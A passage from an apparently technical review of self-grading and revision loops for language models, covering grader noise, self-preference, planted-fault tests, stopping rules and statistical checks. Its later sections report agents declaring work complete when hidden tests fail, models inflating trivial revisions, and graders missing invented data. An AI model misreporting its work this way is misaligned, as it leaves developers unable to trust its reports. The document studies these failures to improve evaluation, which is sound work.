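To measure noise, Alexander had each run's grader score the final version three times, using the same files and record. Two scores for the same project differed by almost 4 points on average. The difference was about 2 points for GPT-6 Sol and Opus, and 5 for GLM. For first versions, Alexander instead reports the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores, which was 6 points. The average difference between pairs of three scores is always two-thirds of that gap, or 4 points here, so the noise was about the same for first and final versions.

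For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, two gradings differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. A difference of 4 points therefore implies a $\sigma$ of about 3.5. If a developer grades each of two versions $k$ times and compares the averages, the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

If a revision changes nothing of substance and each version is graded once, the score still rises by 5 points or more about 16% of the time. This happens about 4% of the time with three gradings per version and almost never with ten.

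In Alexander's runs, 51% of the score changes at the second revision were smaller than the grader's own noise, as were 45% of those at the first. So in half of the runs, nobody could tell from the two scores whether the last revision had helped. Noise explains little of the average improvement, though, because it raises some scores and lowers others. Over 147 runs it would shift the average by only about 0.4 points, compared with the 5 points gained in the last round. The 51% presumably also includes the 34 runs in which the score didn't change. That would help explain why the figure is 76% for Gemini, which gave full marks to half of the projects it graded and so left their writers with nothing to fix.

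Chance affected the writing much more than the grading. Three runs of the same pair ended 21 points apart on average, or 7 points apart without Haiku and GLM. A developer who compares one run of a revision loop with one run of another method is therefore mostly seeing chance differences between the two drafts.

Updating the grader can also change scores in a way that looks like a change in quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, several times each. Changing the model version shifted the average score in all five cases tested, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after an update detected four of the five shifts. Repeated grading doesn't help with this, because each version's scores are consistent. Two gradings were enough to make the scores consistent in this way,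 but on three of the four English essay sets they were still further from the human marks than a second trained human marker's scores were.

### Leniency and self-preference

Alexander's models scored their own final versions about 9 points higher on average than the other six graders did. The individual differences ranged widely:

| Model | Own score minus the average of the other six |
|---|---|
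| Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Opus 5.5 | −7 |

These figures mix self-preference with general leniency. Haiku and Gemini were the most generous graders of everyone's work, with an average of 78%, and Opus and GPT-6 Sol were the strictest, with 55% and 57%. An additive model separates the two. Let $s_{gw}$ be the average score that grader $g$ gives to writer $w$:

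$$s_{gw} = \mu + L_g + Q_w + P_g\,[g=w] + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $L_g$ is the grader's leniency and $Q_w$ is the quality of the writer's work. The bracket is 1 when a model grades itself and 0 otherwise, so $P_g$ is the extra credit it gives its own work. Subtracting the other graders' average for the same work removes the quality term:

$$\text{difference}_g = P_g + (L_g - \text{average } L \text{ of the other graders})$$

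A developer finds $P_g$ by subtracting the grader's general leniency from the raw difference. Alexander doesn't publish this calculation, but one can do it roughly for four models from the reported averages. The average over all seven graders is about 66.5%, so Opus was about 13 points stricter than the other six.

| Model | Raw difference | General leniency | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +37 | +13 | +24 |
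| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 | +13 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 | −11 | +8 |
| Opus 5.5 | −7 | −13 | +6 |

The remainders could be off by several points, because the leniency figures cover first versions as well as final ones. Still, they show that Opus and GPT-6 Sol, which appeared to underrate themselves, were less strict with their own work than with other models' work. This fits Alexander's remark that the two models favour their own work, even though the raw differences seem to contradict it.

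Leniency can't explain the average of 9 points either. When every model grades every other, each grader's leniency raises and lowers the average by equal amounts, so it cancels out across all seven models. Without Haiku, though, the mean of the other six raw differences is only 4 points.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 25 models' replies to people in suicidal crisis. Three models judged the replies against yes-or-no criteria written by clinicians. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, was lenient and seemed to overrate its own replies, but its remaining self-preference after subtraction was slightly negative, and it had ranked itself last of the 25. None of the three judges showed any material self-preference. However, yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for favouritism than Alexander's marks out of 10, and three judges is a small sample.

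A judge's leniency has to be estimated on the task in question. According to *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one set of conversations and among the harshest on another. On the second set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every model's work except its own below the judges' average.

Roytburg and colleagues found, by replacing judges' wrong answers with other models' wrong answers, that what remains after subtraction isn't necessarily favouritism. For example, Alexander gives two figures for Haiku's grades of its own first versions. The 0% figure covers only the three projects that Haiku graded in its own runs, and the 54% figure covers all 21 of its first versions. Alexander concludes from the three zeros that Haiku at least recognises its own poor work, but the larger sample suggests otherwise, since GPT-6 Sol gave the same 21 projects an average of 0% and Opus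 gave them 2%.

Haiku wasn't equally generous to all weak work. GLM's first versions were nearly as poor, and the highest and lowest graders' averages for them were only 10 points apart. But 20 of those 21 projects failed to run, which any grader could see in the record. The main fault in Haiku's own drafts was invented data, which a grader has to notice in the code. When Alexander planted invented data in a good project about earthquakes, Haiku gave it 100% all three times. That project was almost certainly another model's, since none of Haiku's own final versions used the earthquake data. Haiku probably overrates its own drafts mainly because it often misses their most common fault.

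### Revision without feedback, and one long session

For a control, Alexander had the writers revise the same first versions twice more with the usual time and tool calls, but without marks, comments or the record of the run. In another control, each writer started afresh and received the whole allowance, 100 minutes and 140 tool calls, in a single session. The scores below are averages from the six graders other than the writer:

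| Writer | First version | Two revisions without feedback | Two revisions with feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Average | 58 | 65 | 73 | 63 |

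Nearly half of the average gain of 15 points occurred without feedback, and Haiku accounts for much of the rest. For the other six writers, the average rose from 67% to 74% without feedback and to 78% with it, so about two-thirds of their gain came from the chance to keep working. DeepSeek gained 18 points without feedback and 23 with it. A developer who saw only the version with feedback would have credited all 23 points to the grader's comments.

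Feedback made a large difference when a writer had broken a rule without realising it. Haiku's projects stayed near zero until a grader pointed out that the data were invented. Even Haiku's own feedback helped. In the three runs where it graded itself, it scored its first versions at 0, so it had evidently caught the problem. The other graders gave its final versions in those runs 36%, compared with 45% when Opus had been the grader.

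The writers without feedback received neither the grader's comments nor the record of the run, so the controls don't separate the effects of the two. For some writers, the useful part may have been an error message. There were also only three long sessions per writer, and Gemini's low average includes one project that didn't run. The long session didn't always mean more work, because Gemini, Haiku and GPT-6 Sol stopped after using about half of their allowed tool calls, whereas separate rounds had made them start again.

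Another possible comparison is between revision and independent new attempts. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five tries at a problem, either starting afresh each time or revising after feedback on each failure. On one set of specialist reasoning problems, fresh attempts solved at most about 14%, while revision with feedback reached 50%, a much larger benefit than most of Alexander's writers got. But the feedback could draw on the correct answer or the grading criteria, so it could give the model information that more working time would never reveal, whereas Alexander's writers had the full rubric from the start.

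The writers had the rubric, so their gains may partly reflect better targeting of it. The median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300 over the three rounds. When a writer changed a file connected with an item below full marks, the item's score rose 47% of the time and fell 6%. These figures would be much the same whether the analysis had improved or only its presentation. Alexander didn't check whether the analyses were correct, and no person reviewed the projects.

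### Agreement about which projects are better

The strongest evidence in favour of the scores is that six of the seven graders, all except Haiku, ranked the projects similarly. Correlations between pairs of these six ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 when they scored the same first versions or the same final versions. Differences between projects accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for the first versions, and differences between graders for only 4%.

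Noise made up a much larger share of the variation in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, partly because its judges were older and smaller. Alexander's projects also ranged from broken code to polished papers, so a few points of noise seldom put them in the wrong order. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that a grader can correctly rank one writer's second and third versions.

Models can also disagree with people even when they agree with one another. Alexander had the graders mark 56 real student projects that teaching assistants had already marked, using 22 of the rubric items and without a record of a run. Opus had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, although its marks averaged 41 points lower. Haiku's marks averaged only 6 points lower, but its correlation was the lowest, at 0.46. A developer who chose the grader with the smallest average difference would have picked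 the worst one for ranking. Sunkavalli also found that models with very different average marks can rank work about equally well. The 12 models' average marks for the Portuguese essays were as much as 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale, while their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

It isn't clear whose marks for the student projects were right, because teaching assistants may mark generously and Alexander doesn't report a second human marker. The models' own projects all came from one assignment with one detailed rubric. Graders might agree less on work with vaguer standards, and Alexander expects this for research papers.

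### Seven planted faults

Alexander also took a final version that scored 95%, made seven copies and planted one fault in each. Every model graded every copy three times.

| Planted fault | Average score | Largest fall from any one grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | |
| Data invented but described as downloaded | 14% | 100 points |
| An adjustment for latitude missing from the model but described in the paper | 90% | 15 points |
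| Wrong main finding in the headline | 92% | 6 points |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% | 5 points |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% | 7 points |
| Causal claim for a model that shows only an association | 93% | 6 points |
| Broken reference to a table | 95% | 3 points |

Only the invented data had a large effect, and that was because a rule gives any project with invented data a score of 0. Six graders applied the rule every time, and Haiku never did.

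Some of the small falls are about as large as the rubric allows. Tests are worth 4 of the 108 points, so a test script that checks nothing should lower the score by at most 3.7 percentage points, and it lowered it by 3 on average. A broken reference should lower it by about 1. The small fall for the wrong headline result is harder to justify, because that error makes the paper's main claim false. Opus, Gemini and Haiku took off nothing for it. With 21 gradings of each copy, an average fall of 3 percentage points is probably real, but a single grading would not reliably show it. In a revision loop, a writer that corrected only the headline result would usually see no clear rise in its score.

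These marks don't show whether the graders overlooked the faults or noticed them and took off little. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, looked at the text of reviews as well as the scores. They altered five numbers in each of 60 recent research papers so that each contradicted the rest of the paper, and had three Claude models review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, that drop is smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. The models may have noticed fewer errors than the quotations suggest, because the count included numbers quoted in the summary, where a model might repeat a wrong number without noticing the error.

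Correcting errors didn't raise the score either. In another of Nguyen and Bagci's experiments, a model revised papers that contained up to six planted errors. It left about three errors per paper without a checking tool, and none with an automatic check of each number. A new review gave each set of papers an average score of 27 out of 100.

They also found that the score inside the loop rose by about 6 points when Haiku 5.5, a newer model than Alexander's Haiku, revised papers for four rounds and kept the best-scoring of three candidates each time. But fresh reviews of the first and last drafts showed no reliable gain.

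In a pilot with 220 judgments, when the reviewers saw both versions together, they preferred the unaltered paper to the one with five wrong numbers in 88–94% of pairs. The reasons they gave show that they had compared the two texts and checked the arithmetic. Alexander likewise suggests adding comparisons between versions to the rubric scores. Most revision loops score one version at a time, so the reviewer has no correct copy to compare it with.

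## How a model decides that its work is finished

Alexander's writers revised every project exactly twice because the experiment required it. In ordinary use, a developer has to choose a rule for ending the revisions, and most of the common rules rely on the model's own judgement.

| Rule | The loop stops when | What this detects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | A counter reaches its limit | Nothing about the work |
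| Score threshold | A version scores, say, 80 | Good work, a lenient grader or a lucky grading |
| No further gain in score | A new version scores no higher than the last | A revision that didn't help, or an unlucky grading |
| No further change in text | Two versions are nearly the same | A model with few edits left that it wants to make |
| The model's declaration | The model announces that it has finished | The model's opinion, and partly its habits |

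### Counters and scores

A fixed number of rounds is the most common rule in research on self-refinement, according to Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*. They also worked out when a score threshold is the best rule. Let $x$ be the best score so far, from 0 to 1, and $x'$ the best score after one more round. If a perfect score is worth $\beta$ and a round costs $c$, another round is worthwhile when

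$$\beta\,(E[x' \mid x] - x) > c$$

The expected gain from another round of revision shrinks as the score rises, so above some score it no longer covers the cost. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a round cost about one cent. If a perfect program is worth a dollar, the loop should continue only while the expected gain is more than 0.01 per round. On 50 programming tasks, thresholds chosen this way gave better value than any fixed number of rounds from one to six.

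These scores are external feedback, because they came from running the programs and measuring their speed and memory use. A self-score can reach a threshold by luck. Suppose a draft's true quality stays at 75, the threshold is 80, and grader noise has a standard deviation of 4. Each grading has an 11% chance of reaching 80, so a loop that grades ten versions has a 67% chance of passing at least one.

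A rule that stops revision when the score no longer rises is also sensitive to noise. With the same noise, a revision that improves the work by 3 points scores lower than the old version about 30% of the time, so the loop stops just after a real improvement.

Averaging many graders' scores makes the best round easier to find. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for Japanese rice farmers and revised it ten times, with new data analysis each round. Twelve crop scientists and 14 AI models then rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7, in random order. The scientists' average rose from 3.68 to 4.91 at the third revision and fell to 2.64 by the tenth. The models' average rose from 4.78 to 6.21 at the fourth revision and fell to 5.18.

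Although the models' scores were much too high, they peaked only one round later than the scientists' scores. But the models rated the last version above the first, while the scientists rated it well below. A developer who compared only the models' scores for those two versions would have concluded that ten revisions had helped.

### When the text stops changing

Without using a model's score, a program can check whether a text has stopped changing. It finds the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, then divides by the length of the longer version. The result, the normalised edit distance, is 0 for identical texts.

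In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They counted an abstract as settled when two revisions in a row each had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. All 50 settled, usually within the first few rounds. At a temperature of 0, every abstract went through at least one revision unchanged, but 8% changed again in the last round, so one unchanged round doesn't prove that a model has finished.

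The settled versions were probably better written. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged ten of the abstracts and preferred the final version to both the original and the first revision every time. The task was to improve the style and leave the facts alone, so the revising model could do it by rereading. Edit distance is a much weaker guide to whether the content is right. Adding "not" to an abstract of 1,500 characters gives a distance below 0.003 but can reverse the main finding.

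*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) examined tasks where the content could be wrong. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 144 sequences of ten iterations each, covering arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions. In half the sequences, the model saw only its previous output and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. In the other half, it also received one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third iteration.

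Without an outside check, the average edit distance, which measures how much text the models changed, fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two iterations to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly, so the models were settling on a wording without correcting their mistakes. After an outside check, the edit distance rose by 28%, though the changes may or may not have been correct.

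DeVilling cautions that all three models were small, that a single check is a minimal intervention, and that the study made no direct comparison with methods such as Self-Refine. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences without a check settled by the study's main criterion, and Gemini's outputs were still changing in the later iterations, with an edit distance of 0.167. DeVilling nonetheless interprets the pattern as a structural limit on self-correction. That interpretation goes too far, because the instruction ruled out new information, and newer models have corrected many of their own errors on problems where checking is easy.

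### Several rules on the same drafts

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested several stopping rules on identical drafts, so differences in writing couldn't affect the comparison. A small model answered 60 questions from supplied passages and revised each answer over six rounds. The same model also critiqued the answers and scored their quality from 0 to 1.

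| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always stop after three | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Pick the round with the highest score | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens, because the critic almost never approved an answer. Stopping once an answer's meaning stopped changing saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. Keeping the first draft saved far more, also with no detectable loss. Revision had not measurably improved these answers, so almost any rule for stopping early would have looked good.

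Only the last row differs significantly from the result of six rounds, and Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is harder than deciding when to stop. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) also treats the two decisions as linked. Some of the 0.115 gain is probably luck, because the same gradings were used to choose the best draft and to measure its quality. Even if all six drafts were equally good, grader noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 would produce the whole gain.

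### Six models that could declare themselves finished

A model can also end the loop by declaring that further revision isn't worthwhile. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one and tested it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft. It could then adopt the draft as the next version, reject it, or declare convergence, meaning it judged that further changes would not help.

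The models had three assignments: to create a better version of themselves, to create a happier version, and to do whatever they liked. The instructions for all three said that stopping was acceptable. Each model attempted each assignment three times, which gave 54 runs, usually limited to 20 versions each.

| Model | Runs in which it declared convergence | Average final version | Test conversations per version | Drafts rejected |
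|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in one of nine. To see whether the limit had cut GPT-4o off too early, Stroganov let one of its runs continue to 101 versions, but the model still didn't declare convergence.

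GPT-4o described version 50 of that run as a "significant improvement" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. The prompt had the same eight sections as version 49, and most changes were to adjectives and headings. For example, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering".

In GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new, although the prompts hardly grew. Grok-4 sometimes changed very few words. In one run it added only "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". A rule that stops revision once the text barely changes would have stopped Grok-4 there but let GPT-4o continue, although both changes look trivial.

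### Whether the new versions were better

Stroganov also tested whether new versions from the improvement runs produced better answers. A model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the older prompt and once with the newer one. The same model, using the older prompt, then judged the two unlabelled answers in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini was no longer available for this test.

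| Model | Newer version better | Older version better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons, which ran from its first version to its 96th. This suggests that its revisions made little difference, but its choice always depended on the order of the answers, so it could have missed small improvements. If it had chosen at random, the same answer would have won in both orders in about half of the comparisons. A second judge, the same model without any self-written prompt, gave similar results overall but probably had similar weaknesses.

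The new versions of GPT-5.1's prompts lost more often than they won. The prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 in this assignment, and the judge repeatedly preferred the older prompts' more concise answers.

Opus appears to have made real improvements, but six of its ten comparisons were between its first prompt and no prompt. Only six comparisons for the two Claude models tested later changes. The changes were better in two, worse in two, and neither consistently preferred nor rejected in the other two. These are too few to establish whether the Claude models stopped at the right time, and nobody tested what further revisions would have achieved.

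Stroganov also searched 631 notes in which the models explained their evaluations and decisions during the improvement runs. No model considered in these notes that an apparent difference between two versions might be due to chance, and none repeated a test to find out. The search relied on keywords, followed by a reading of every match, so it could have missed unusual phrasing. Even so, the models that stopped accounted for noise no better than the ones that continued, since both treated a single conversation per test as decisive.

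### The model, the task and the testing

Stroganov concludes that stopping depended mainly on the model and less on the assignment. The published counts for all 54 runs support this. The choice of model accounts for about half of the variation in whether a run stopped, and the assignment for about 15%.

But much of that result comes from the two Claude models, which stopped regardless of the assignment. The other four stopped in 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal, 3 of 12 when trying to become happier, and 1 of 12 when trying to improve. For these four, the assignment accounts for about 35% of the variation and the model for about 20%. Whether a model declares itself finished therefore depends partly on the model and, for some models, heavily on the request.

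The Claude models ran about three to seven times as many test conversations per version as the others and rejected most of their drafts, so they may have had more evidence when they declared convergence, rather than stopping merely out of habit. Part of the link between stopping and rejecting drafts is automatic, because a model that stops usually leaves its last drafts unused. More testing didn't always lead to stopping. On the improvement assignment, Grok-4 reused 37 test questions from earlier versions, far more than any other model, and never declared convergence. Some other property of the Claude models could explain both the testing and the stopping.

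Nine runs per model, three for each assignment, are too few to estimate rates precisely. One different outcome would change a model's rate on an assignment by 33 percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each model was the only judge of its own work. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper.

### Current agents that report completion

Newer models still often declare work complete when it isn't. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models chains of 5 to 15 large programming requests, each building on the model's own earlier code. They graded every step with tests that were mostly hidden from the models. The models reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of the steps that failed.

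Agents failed 57% of the steps they reported as complete in this way, compared with 65% of all steps. These reports were more informative from some models than from others. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26% of the steps they reported as complete and 43% of all steps, while those using Grok 4.7 failed 82% and 86%. One missed check failed the whole step, and most steps also retested earlier work, so an agent could complete the new request correctly and still fail because of an old fault.

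Few agents had run out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and successful sessions lasted about as long as unsuccessful ones. Agents can also continue for too long. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a coding task needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to recognise this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% it still continued until it reached a limit.

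Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but gave floating elements the wrong size. Only 2 public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. An agent's own tests can be worse, because an agent that has misread the specification will write tests based on the same misreading. When other runs passed the same steps, the main difference was that the agent checked its work against something independent, such as an established test suite or the behaviour of the original program.

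## What a rising, steady or falling score establishes

A developer watching a revision loop usually sees only a series of scores. The scores may climb from 70 to 88, stay at 85, drift down, or bounce between 78 and 84. Each pattern has several possible causes, and the developer can seldom tell from the scores alone which one produced it.

### Four patterns and their possible causes

| Pattern | Possible cause | What a developer would find if it were true |
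|---|---|---|
| Rising | The work is getting better | Readers or tests outside the loop also favour the later versions |
| Rising | The software keeps the luckiest score | The chosen version scores lower when graded again |
| Rising | The grader expects progress | The same text scores higher when labelled as a later round |
| Rising | Revisions add something the grader likes, such as confident wording | Rewording alone raises the score |
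| Steady | The work is finished | Planted faults lower the score, and outside readers find little left to fix |
| Steady | The scale has reached its ceiling | Planted faults lower the score, but a version known to be better doesn't raise it |
| Steady | The grader misses the remaining fault | Planting another fault of that kind doesn't lower the score |
| Steady | The model repeats its last number | The score changes once the earlier scores are hidden |
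| Steady | Repairs and new faults cancel out | Results on single criteria change while the total doesn't |
| Falling | The work is getting worse | Outside readers or tests favour the earlier versions |
| Falling | The critic has become stricter | The first draft also scores lower if the critic grades it now |
| Oscillating | Grader noise | The peaks move to other versions when all of them are graded again |
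| Oscillating | Each revision undoes the one before | Every second version is nearly the same text |

The meaning of a rising score depends on which scores the developer plots. If the software keeps only higher-scoring versions, luck alone will make the recorded score rise. Luck is unlikely to produce an unbroken rise when every version's score is included, since five versions of equal quality, graded with independent noise, come out in ascending order only once in 120 times. Such a rise probably has a systematic cause, which could be better work or a growing bias in the scoring.

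A score sometimes rises because the work has improved. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models reviewed research papers, and the review scores rose after revision. Two annotators checked 22 pairs of papers to see whether the revisions had addressed the reviewers' complaints, and the results were consistent with the higher scores. But addressing a complaint improves a paper only if the complaint was sound.

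A steady score is especially hard to interpret. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8. Two models that read the same manuscripts without the figures gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. With such a grader, a loop could turn a bad manuscript into a good one and the score would hardly move. A steady score can also reflect the trend correctly but overstate the level. When Zhou extended the training on self-judged answers to five iterations, the judge's score stayed near 0.9 while accuracy stayed flat and far lower.

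A falling score can reflect a real decline in the work. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B gradually declined as it refined its own answers, because errors in the earlier drafts influenced the later ones. Its accuracy improved when it answered many times independently and took the majority answer. But a score can also fall because the critic has become stricter, perhaps in response to a growing list of complaints in the conversation or after the provider updated the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) recommends version control for anyone who uses models to review papers. The simplest check is to give the critic the first draft again, presented as the latest version. If its average score was 80 before and is 72 now, the critic has become stricter.

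Noise alone can make a score oscillate. If all versions are equally good and the noise is independent, the middle of any three successive scores is the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time. If the oscillation persists when each version is graded several times, the critic's feedback may be alternating between opposite changes, such as adding detail in one round and cutting it in the next.

### How far a rise should move the odds

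A rise in the score is evidence of improvement only to the extent that it is more likely when the work has improved than when it hasn't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{improved} \mid \text{rise})}{P(\text{not improved} \mid \text{rise})} = \frac{P(\text{improved})}{P(\text{not improved})} \times \frac{P(\text{rise} \mid \text{improved})}{P(\text{rise} \mid \text{not improved})}$$

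In a made-up revision loop, the self-score rises after 90% of revisions that improve the work and 80% of those that don't. Before seeing the score, a developer thinks a revision is as likely as not to have helped. If the score rises, the odds of improvement go from even to $0.9/0.8$, or 1.125 to 1. The probability of improvement therefore goes from 50% to about 53%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the rise.

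Suppose a blind test favours the new version after 80% of real improvements and 10% of other revisions. It misses more improvements than the self-score does, but the ratio is 8, so a result favouring the new version raises the probability that the revision helped from 50% to 89%. If only one revision in five helps, the same result raises the probability from 20% to 67%.

In the loop with rates of 90% and 80%, a score that fails to rise is stronger evidence than one that rises. The score fails to rise after 10% of real improvements and 20% of other revisions, so a failure to rise lowers the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 33%. Five rises in a row would bring the probability to 64% if they were independent, but if one habit of the grader caused all five, they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single rise.

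A developer can measure how often the score rises when nothing has improved by scoring copies and rewordings of old versions. To measure how often it rises after a real improvement, the developer can damage some good drafts and count how often the originals score higher than the damaged versions.

### Seven tests

| Test | What the developer does | What it can rule out | What it leaves standing |
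|---|---|---|---|
| Blind order | Removes round numbers and earlier scores, then shuffles the versions | An expectation that later versions are better | A liking for something the revisions added |
| Unchanged or reworded version | Puts a copy or a paraphrase in the place of a revision | A rise that comes with every round, or from new wording alone | Surface changes that the paraphrase didn't make |
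| Planted fault | Damages one copy in a known way and scores both | A stuck score, or a grader blind to that fault | Blindness to other faults |
| Another scoring prompt | Asks for the same judgement in different words | A ranking that depends on one phrasing | Errors that occur under every phrasing |
| Repeated scoring | Grades each version several times and averages | Luck | Any error that is the same each time |
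| Fresh context | Scores each version in a new conversation | Effects of the earlier conversation | Errors the model makes in any conversation |
| Outside measure | Compares the scores with tests, hidden questions or human ratings | Mistakes that the writer and the grader share | Whatever the outside measure doesn't cover |

Hiding the round numbers removes the effect of expectation, while false labels show how large that effect is. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by older software. The models saw the same texts without labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. Their verdicts and explanations changed substantially with the labels. Tapwal and colleagues markedly reduced the effect by making the model write notes that cite the source text,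 then locking the notes before it gave any score. A developer could test for the effect of round numbers by presenting the same draft once as version 1 and once as version 6.

The score of a reworded version depends on the kind of rewording. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), models rewrote 60 conference papers, and the scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale of 1 to 10. The experiment in *Style over Substance?* (2026) varied one feature of the language at a time. When rewriting made a paper sound more confident, most of the decisions that changed favoured the confident version, whereas changing only the apparent language proficiency shifted decisions about equally in both directions. A single paraphrase in a neutral tone could therefore miss a bias towards confident writing. If the rubric includes clarity, a clearer sentence is a real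 improvement and not just a change of wording.

Planted faults should likewise vary in kind and size. When Nguyen and Bagci removed the whole experiments section and every table from research papers, Opus 5.5 lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100, Sonnet 5.5 by about 2.5, and Haiku 5.5 not at all. A steady score from that Haiku reviewer would be no evidence that a paper still contained its results. In Chen and colleagues' study of small edits to scientific claims, all seven judges detected broadened claims more often than more strongly worded ones, by an average of 12 percentage points. A developer who planted only broadened claims would overestimate how well those judges detect faults.

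A grader that changed its score after every edit would pass the planted-fault test, so that test means little without the reworded version as a control. Together, the two tests show whether the score responds to changes in quality and not to changes in wording alone.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating and revising content, combines several of these precautions. The judge scored each output three times without knowing which experimental condition had produced it, and the researchers used the median. A person reviewed any criterion where the scores differed by two points or more, or where all three were different. Identical outputs shared one recorded score, so noise couldn't create a difference between them. Sharing a score is sensible for comparing systems, but a developer who wants to measure the noise has to grade the copies again.

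Rewording the scoring prompt is useful mainly for checking the ranking of the versions. If two prompts with the same meaning produce different rankings, the developer shouldn't rely on either until an outside measure shows which is right.

### Hidden questions about a specification

An outside measure can be something other than a person or a set of software tests. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) built one for the written descriptions that companies need when they replace old software. They took 15 programs from CardDemo, a sample credit-card application, and had Opus 4.6 revise an English description of each one seven times.

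Each probe pairs a question about the program's behaviour with an answer taken from its code. In an example from the paper, the question is which base discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, and the code gives 15%. A model answers from the description alone, and a separate call compares the two answers. The share of questions on which they agree is the description's fidelity.

The reviser received the failures on one set of questions, newly written for each round. A fixed set of 911 other questions measured progress, and the reviser never saw those questions or the results on them. Erata and colleagues also tried other ways of revising and scored them on the same 911:

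| Method | Agreement on the hidden questions |
|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 58.7% |
| One revision guided by failed questions | 78.4% |
| Seven revisions in which the model compared code and description unaided | 81.7% |
| Seven revisions guided by new questions each time | 88.5% |
| Seven revisions guided by the same questions each time | 90.8% |

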